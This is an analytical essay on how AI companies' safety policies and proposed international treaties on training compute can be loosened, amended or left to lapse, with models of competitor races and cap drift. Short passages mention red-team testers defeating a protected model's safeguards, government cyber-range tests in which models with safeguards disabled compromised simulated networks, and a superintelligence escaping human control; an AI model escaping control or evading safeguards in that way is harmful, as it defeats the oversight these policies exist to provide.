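Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. It had a narrow exception for competitors' behavior. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made the tests less specific. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

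Other revisions removed particular promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, or sets of safeguards, before it reached the third. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not call for it.

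Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further and removed the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

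An appendix on competitors, added in the same revision, restores part of the old promise under certain conditions. The first two rows below apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic would classify a model this way if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
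|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
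| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other three and describes the situation Anthropic considers likely. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

Another difference between the two companies' policies is that secrecy among developers tends to preserve OpenAI's promise and suspend Anthropic's. OpenAI cannot use its exception if it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, so its safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals takes effect only if Anthropic can tell what they are doing.

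Even critics of version 3.0 had mixed reactions. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but credited it with doing so openly instead of changing the rules just before a release.

### Who can change the promises?

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. This policy has no competitor exception. A company can therefore keep one set of promises that a regulator may enforce and another, in some respects more ambitious, that it can loosen when a rival does.

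| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on changes | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The legal department oversees updates; material ones go to board members for oversight |
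| What the company must publish | The new text and a list of changes, by the day they take effect | An acknowledgement if it uses the competitor exception, with no deadline | Material changes and the reasons for them, within 30 days |
| Regular review of the policy | No fixed date | At least once a year | At least once a year |

Anthropic's board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Both the board and the trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger from rivals' models. Such a report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. At OpenAI, the chief executive's team appoints the advisory group and can act without it.

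Even with these procedures, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one that let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports. The July version clarified the threshold for counting a model as highly capable. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was steady or slowing. The delay commitments depend on that threshold, so a change to its definition can affect when the company has to stop.

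### Anthropic's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. He also announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for the law or its rivals. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but researchers can still use it for safety and security work.

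Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

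Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model about 85 percent of the time, while a 90-day wait would leave them almost always working with the previous one. A company that accepted the longer wait alone would give up much more than one whose rivals also had to wait, which may explain why Anthropic's own figure is much lower.

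Amodei has described two revisions Anthropic may make, lengthening the 14-day wait and lengthening the pretraining delay, and both would make the measures stricter. But Parekh reports that Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and Amodei writes only that the company hopes to formalize them over time. Until it does, rivals would be unwise to base their own plans on the 14-day wait.

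### Three firms that copy the least careful

Suppose firms A, B and C each promise to test every new model for 12 weeks before release. Each firm's policy also lets it match the shortest testing period any rival uses. If C cuts its testing to four weeks, A and B can do the same without breaking their promises.

A false report can have the same effect. Suppose a newspaper reports that C tested its latest model for only four weeks, when those four weeks were just the final stage of testing.

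| Event | A tests for | B tests for | C tests for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three follow the original promise | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| A believes the report and matches it | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| B sees what A has done | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| C sees what A and B have done | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The newspaper corrects its report | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

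The correction comes too late, because each firm can now point to two rivals that really do test for four weeks. All three have followed their policies throughout, and none decided to be the first to reduce its testing.

The danger grows with the number of firms. Suppose each firm has a 5 percent chance per year of either loosening first or being the subject of a false report, independently of the others. With three firms, the chance that at least one such event releases them all within three years is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. With six firms, it is about 60 percent.

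OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would help with false reports. If every firm had to test for at least a week longer than its least careful rival, A would have cut to five weeks, and B and C to six. Once the report was corrected, A would have to go up to seven, which would push the others up until all three were back at 12. The requirement would help much less if a rival really had cut its testing to four weeks and stayed there, because A and B could settle at five.

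Real safeguards are also harder to compare than weeks of testing. One firm may have better security and another better monitoring, so each of the three could sincerely believe it was the most careful and keep its safeguards at a low level.

### The case against an unconditional promise

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that promising to pause regardless of what other developers do could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the company says, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

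A careful firm loses more when its precautions delay work on the next model than when they delay only the release of a finished one. Suppose each new model takes 14 weeks to build. If A must finish 12 weeks of testing before it starts the next model, it completes four models in two years. C, with four weeks of testing, completes almost six. But if A can build the next model while it tests the last one, it stays only eight weeks behind C. The argument for an exception is therefore stronger for rules that stop development, such as the old commitment to pause training, than for rules that only delay a release.

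Amodei adds that a leading company can prompt others to improve their safety practices. He says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he told them to explain this to the companies they had turned down, and that those companies often then became more interested in the practice. Companies do borrow from each other's safety policies to some extent. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. But companies can copy a looser policy as easily as a stricter one.

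This defence is weak because every firm can use it. If A, B and C each continue because a pause would put the other two ahead, all three continue, even if each would prefer that they all stopped. They can use the defence even when no rival has been careless. When Anthropic changed its policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Recent events suggest that companies can exercise some caution on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that the company says it makes such decisions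 without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. By November it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in, however, and a company may find it easier to stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident than for a year because of a danger that hasn't materialized.

### Would better conditions fix the exception?

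Public notice helps only if it comes before the change. In the three-firm example, if A announced the cut to its testing on the day it made it, B would learn only that it could do the same. If A had to announce its plan and its evidence 30 days in advance, C could show that the report was wrong. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires such notice. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and OpenAI must acknowledge an adjustment but has no deadline for doing so.

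Proof of the rival's conduct would prevent most mistakes but not real departures. If false reports accounted for 3 percentage points of the 5 percent annual risk and proof eliminated them all, the chance of a collapse among three firms within three years would fall from 37 to about 17 percent. Outside evaluators with access to each company could supply the proof. Amodei regards these evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They would also make Anthropic's conditional promises more useful, since these require strong evidence that rivals are being careful.

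A fixed floor would limit the damage from real departures. If A and B could never test for less than eight weeks, C's cut to four would bring them down to eight and no further. Testing would then take them four weeks longer than C, compared with eight weeks longer under an unconditional promise of 12 weeks. But a company that can rewrite its policy alone can also rewrite the floor, so the floor would need outside protection, such as a law or a contract that someone else could enforce.

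None of these conditions would restore the safeguards once the reason for loosening them had gone, but an expiry date could. If every use of the exception lapsed after 90 days unless the firm produced fresh evidence about a rival, A would have to return to 12 weeks when the newspaper's error came to light. The evidence would have to concern a rival that had loosened its safeguards first, because otherwise A could cite B, which had only copied A.

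## How would proposed AI treaties change or lift their own limits?

A treaty could give a safety limit the outside protection that a company's own policy lacks, but governments have not yet agreed to limit the training of AI models. The United States and China are still working out how to discuss the subject. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

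In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. They would still have to settle how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Neither step limits development, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Clauses that would change or lift a limit on training therefore exist only in drafts.

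### A halt that two governments control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval.

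The ban starts at 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the 10^27 cap in the earlier examples and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improve.

Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body is a staff of experts under a Director-General. Articles III, IV and XIV divide the power to make changes between the two bodies.

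| What changes | Who decides | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds, technical definitions and inspection methods | The technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | Indefinitely |
| The thresholds, the size of monitored chip clusters and the boundaries of banned research, when waiting would be dangerous | The Director-General alone | 30 days, unless the Council approves it |
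| Exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars | The technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | Indefinitely |
| The purposes of the articles and the structure of the two bodies | The Council, by consensus | Indefinitely |

The Director-General can use the emergency power to tighten the agreement quickly, but the change lasts only a month without further approval. If an American company discovered a method that made a model trained with 10^24 operations far more dangerous, the Director-General could lower the threshold the same day. Thirty days later, the United States could refuse its approval, and the old threshold would return. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then impose the same change again.

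It is also unclear how a routine technical change takes effect. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, while under Article XIV it "may change" details subject to the veto. If the Council consents by not voting, a routine change would remain in force without a vote, while an emergency change would need one.

Amendments to the main text give the Council even more power. It must send each proposal to all the parties with an explanation, and they may suggest amendments too, but an amendment needs only the Council's consent. Two governments could therefore rewrite the duties of every other member. Bélanger and Morin found that environmental treaties almost never allow this.

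Scher and colleagues argue that requiring fewer parties to agree makes the treaty more responsive, and that the consensus rule protects it from short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But the rule also makes outdated thresholds harder to tighten.

The Council must hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues chose this interval over the five years typical of arms control because AI changes quickly, and they think it may need to be even shorter. All parties may attend, but the conference cannot change the text. The technical body can gather evidence faster by testing models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds still make sense.

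### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date, and its articles contain no relaxation condition. Scher and colleagues instead suggest some in the accompanying paper:

- a field of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a years-long record of solving problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
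- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI.

Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Even if they met every condition, the ban on superintelligence would remain until the Council amended it. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They argue that a five-year halt might substantially reduce the danger but might also be too short, and that leaders can shorten a long halt if they later decide it is safe.

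A state can leave sooner under the same "extraordinary events" test as in older arms treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it has to surrender or disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also loses its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it may still face "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

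Japan used its notice period under the naval treaty to design larger ships, but a state leaving this agreement would spend its notice year dismantling what it needed for a race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond any they readily found in older treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They also suggest stronger measures, such as switches that the United States and China could use to permanently shut off each other's chips.

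The weakness is that a state leaving to build more powerful AI would probably refuse to give up its chips. The other states could threaten a small country with force, but if the United States or China refused, enforcement could mean a confrontation between nuclear powers.

### The version published with a book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related proposal that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft bans the same training runs but divides power among more states, with a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Article XIV contains the amendment rules.

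| | Scher and colleagues | Book version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine technical changes | Any Council member can veto | A majority of the council decides |
| Emergency changes after 30 days | End unless every Council member approves | End unless a majority approves |
| Exceptions to the training ban | Any Council member can veto | Two-thirds of the council must approve |
| Amendments to the main text | Need only the Council's consensus | Need acceptance by every party, or no objection within 90 days of a council recommendation |
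| No reply to a request for a medium-sized training run | The run cannot start | The run may start after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time |

In the book version, ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower the training threshold even if the United States and China both objected. This would keep one leading AI power from blocking a justified change, but neither country would likely accept a treaty that let others set its limits.

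Lifting the ban on superintelligence would be much harder, because it would require an amendment. A third of the parties must first agree to consider the amendment, and any single party can then block it. So a small state with no AI industry could keep the ban in place after every other member thought the danger had passed.

### Finke's criteria for lifting a cap

Finke examined how a treaty might define when its limit should loosen. Eight earlier regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, offered little guidance because none specified an achievement that would end the treaty. They mainly addressed what happens when a state wants to leave before the goal is met.

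Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training computation. In this scenario, a few states outside the agreement have some ability to develop frontier AI. The signatories cannot shut down one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months and that governments take the danger of AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s.

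Under these assumptions, Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, listed here from most to least important.

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the cap in place.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to act on its own changing view of the danger.
- Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
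- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
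| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

(Finke's discussion of the first type rates its precedent as low, although the summary of grades has it as medium.)

A fixed time limit scores badly on accuracy because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expect the cap to expire can also spend the final years preparing for larger runs. An absence of incidents is easier to misread than you would expect from its grades. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately, and good behaviour by limited models is weak evidence that more powerful ones will behave well. A global AI project might let developers stop racing, but any state whose membership was required could keep the cap in place by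 refusing to join.

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only type with high accuracy. But it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. A panel of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the cap, but governments might not accept its judgement. A treaty could instead list research problems that scientists must solve, or tests that an AI system must pass.

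Finke's example shows that such a test could easily mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. Many succeeded in some cases, but none succeeded in all ten. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have loosened its cap because of a safeguard that outsiders quickly defeated.

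Finke recommends letting the parties write the conditions after the cap takes effect. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The conditions would need the parties' approval, which should keep them from being much too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

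### Are four months the right notice period?

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a site using a gigawatt of power would take twelve. Finke uses the shorter figure, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap when the outsider's data centre opened.

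If construction takes an outsider four months, a four-month notice period frees a member in time only if the member notices the construction immediately. A member that learns of it after three months remains bound until month seven, three months after the outsider can start training. To be free in time, it would need a one-month notice period. If construction takes twelve months, a nine-month notice period would be short enough for a member that learns of it after three months.

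The delay may matter less than it appears from these figures, because the outsider's first model would only reach the cap, and the members are already there. If training takes three months, the outsider finishes that model in month seven, when the member is again free to exceed the cap. The member would fall behind only if the outsider could then train well above the cap before the member did.

More seriously, Finke's scenario does not include a member that leaves to get ahead of the others. Such a member would probably have data centres already, and could use the notice period to prepare, as Japan did. The other members would want as much warning as possible, so a long notice period would protect them better in this case, even though a short one gives better protection against an outsider.

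A treaty could set two notice periods for withdrawal. It might let a member leave after one month if inspectors or several members' intelligence services confirmed that a non-member was preparing to exceed the cap, and require twelve months' notice otherwise. But a one-month exit that depends on shared intelligence would invite disputes over the evidence, and resolving them might take most of the month.

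### Approving models one at a time

A cap on computation needs lifting partly because computation is an imperfect measure of danger. Finke notes that a restriction on dangerous abilities themselves, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, might not need a condition for relaxing it. But nobody has yet defined those abilities in a way that developers could not manipulate.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that uses a compute threshold only to decide which models need close scrutiny. Developers above the threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

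Under a conditional treaty, a developer that passed its audit could continue while another waited, and governments would not have to agree that AI in general had become safe. An outdated threshold would also do less damage, since it would send the wrong models to the auditors but would not ban or permit them outright. But the treaty would depend heavily on the auditors. A flawed test could let through every model with the problem it failed to detect, whereas under a fixed cap it might lead to one bad decision about the cap every few years.

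Governments could also start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and institutions and leaves most detailed rules to later agreements called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, argues that this may be the most workable option for AI if the convention has a wide scope but also includes specific duties where states already agree. The American and Chinese understanding on nuclear command could be one such duty.

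A framework convention is easier to sign because states do not have to settle the hardest questions first, but it can leave a danger unregulated while they negotiate. The 1985 ozone convention, for instance, set no binding limits on harmful chemicals; the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Finke thinks AI develops too quickly for that order and would reverse it, so that the limit applies immediately and states then negotiate how to lift it.

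### Should the limit lapse or stand?

Finke's proposed cap would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions or an extension. The cap proposed by Scher and colleagues would stay until both leading powers agreed to change it, so a disagreement would keep that cap in place but let Finke's expire.

Suppose two governments must decide whether to keep a cap, and each, judging independently, has an 80 percent chance of being right about whether it is still needed.

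| Rule | Chance of ending a cap that is still needed | Chance of keeping a cap that is no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| The cap lapses unless both renew it | 36% | 4% |
| The cap stands unless both lift it | 4% | 36% |

The governments are equally well informed under both rules, but they make different mistakes. If the cap is as likely to be needed as not, a standing limit is better when ending a necessary cap would do more harm than keeping an unnecessary one.

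The best argument for a standing limit is that a superintelligence that escaped human control could cause permanent harm. A state that hoped to win a race would have a strong reason to vote against renewal, and under Finke's rule it could block renewal alone. With 32 NATO members and China, the chance of unanimous support would be only about 51 percent even if each state were 98 percent likely to vote for an extension. Finke suggests a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would reduce this problem.

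The best argument for making limits expire is that states may never sign a limit that any one rival can keep in place forever. A government's view of AI may change quickly, and people die when medical progress is delayed. A country that was ahead when the limit began might veto its removal to preserve its lead, whatever the evidence on safety. If the limit had an expiry date, that country would need the other members' consent to extend it.

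People's views on how long a treaty should last also depend on how long they think safety research needs. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Somebody who accepts that estimate could be comfortable with a five-year term, but somebody who expects the research to take decades, as Scher and colleagues do, would expect the race to resume when the term ended, before the research was finished.

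After five years, states could hold a renewal vote in which a majority decides how long to extend the cap, with no option to let it lapse, as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would assure states that they could revisit the cap, while preventing any one state from ending it by refusing to cooperate.

### Should members be able to leave?

Finke would include a withdrawal clause only if a state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Otherwise Finke would omit it, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from other arms treaties. The naval treaty is weak evidence for a permanent ban on withdrawal and better evidence for a temporary one, because Japan lawfully ended the treaty as soon as its minimum term allowed.

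The case against a right to withdraw is that such a treaty depends on only a few members. If the United States and China could each legally leave, both might keep chips and plans ready in case of a withdrawal, and each would see the other's preparations as a reason to continue its own.

However, a ban on leaving cannot stop a powerful state from leaving. Finke argues that a state with too little freedom under the agreement is more likely to violate it, especially if the others cannot shut down its data centres. A lawful exit at least gives the others a warning. Some states may also refuse to sign without a right to leave. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government with that priority would be very unlikely to accept a cap that it could not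 leave if China cheated.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about enforcement. Scher and colleagues expect members to deny chips to outsiders and, if necessary, destroy the outsiders' AI hardware, so a member should seldom need to leave to protect itself. Finke assumes that members have no reliable way to stop an outsider. A government would give up little by accepting very restrictive exit terms if it trusted the coalition to stop outsiders. Without that trust, it would be agreeing to surrender its chips just when it needed them to catch up.

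## How often must the rules change when capabilities grow this fast?

Any limit on training computation goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Finke points out that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, since better algorithms and data would keep improving the models. Parties that want a cap to stay equally strict therefore have to keep lowering it, and how often depends mainly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

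### Why the same computation produces better models

Researchers measure efficiency by how much less computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. Comparisons of such models suggest a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

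Much of the gain may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. Developers now filter web text heavily and add text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. Such comparisons usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

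Distillation could let a small company copy a dangerous model while staying below the threshold at which safety duties begin. If a cap bound every developer, distillation would do less to raise the highest capability available, because nobody could train a larger model to distill from.

A cap might also slow the efficiency gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. Much of the rest seems to appear only in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If developers could no longer enlarge their runs, they would stop getting these gains,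 and a cap would go out of date more slowly than past trends suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a millionth of the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

### How large is the yearly gain?

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023 and on pre-training alone. Estimates based on newer models are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, which also published the Scher draft, covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

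The ranges are wide because companies often keep their training computation secret, which leaves researchers with few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Some companies also have better methods than others at any given time, so a difference between two companies' models can reflect skill rather than progress.

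### The falling cost of a benchmark score

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, based on the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

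These are costs of running a finished model, so they also reflect cheaper chips and competition among sellers. The cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the contribution of algorithms by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a gain of about threefold per year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

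The 13-fold figure is therefore the wrong one for negotiators to use in setting a training cap. It matters more for rules on who may use a model. If costs fall 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $1 million to run today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

### How far a fixed cap drifts

Suppose training efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the parties review their cap every R years, and a change takes L years to bind. The cap then reflects the evidence from one review until the change from the next review takes effect, R + L years later. By that time it has drifted by a factor of

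g^(R + L).

With g = 3, R = 3 and L = 1.5, the drift is 3^4.5, or about 140. By then, a cap of 10^27 operations would permit models that would have required 1.4 × 10^29 operations at the earlier review.

| Review every | Change binds after | Drift if g = 3 | If g = 10 | If g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18 months | 140 | 32,000 | 720,000 |
| 1 year | 8 months | 6 | 46 | 150 |
| 6 months | 1 month | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
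| 3 months | 1 month | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Scher and colleagues chose a three-year interval for review conferences, and the shortest wait under shipping's tacit acceptance procedure is 18 months. The eight months in the second row is roughly how long the 2007 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol took. Even at that pace, a cap would drift 46-fold if g were 10.

To keep the drift within threefold, R + L can be at most ln 3 / ln g years, which is one year if g is 3, just under six months if g is 10, and about four months if g is 20.

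If parties expect the cap to drift threefold before they can change it, they can allow for this by setting it at a third of the level they consider safe. A margin for 140-fold drift would make the cap extremely strict at first. Even the Scher draft's low threshold of 10^24 operations might not stay low for long. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about 5 × 10^24, and a developer limited to 10^24 could match that model after about a year and a half if g were 3, or eight months if g were 10.

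Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. If such restrictions cut g from 3 to 1.5, the parties could take 2.7 years instead of one to review and change the cap without letting it drift more than threefold. But it is harder for inspectors to detect this research than to count chips.

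### Jumps between reviews

The formula assumes steady progress, but 2026 brought sudden jumps. One appears in OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that it has dropped below 0.8, from about 0.91 for GPT-4.

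Reviewers who relied on this measure in late 2025 could easily have concluded that the cap needed no change. But OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and a cap would have blocked some of that computing power. OpenAI also tested its models on a fairly small amount of text, so part of the acceleration may come from how it measured them.

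Tests of hacking ability also changed quickly. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

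On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reported that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them.

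The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, which a cap could have prevented. Still, parties that reviewed their rules each March would have found in 2026 that no model had passed the easier test, and by their 2027 review the harder test would have been out of date for months.

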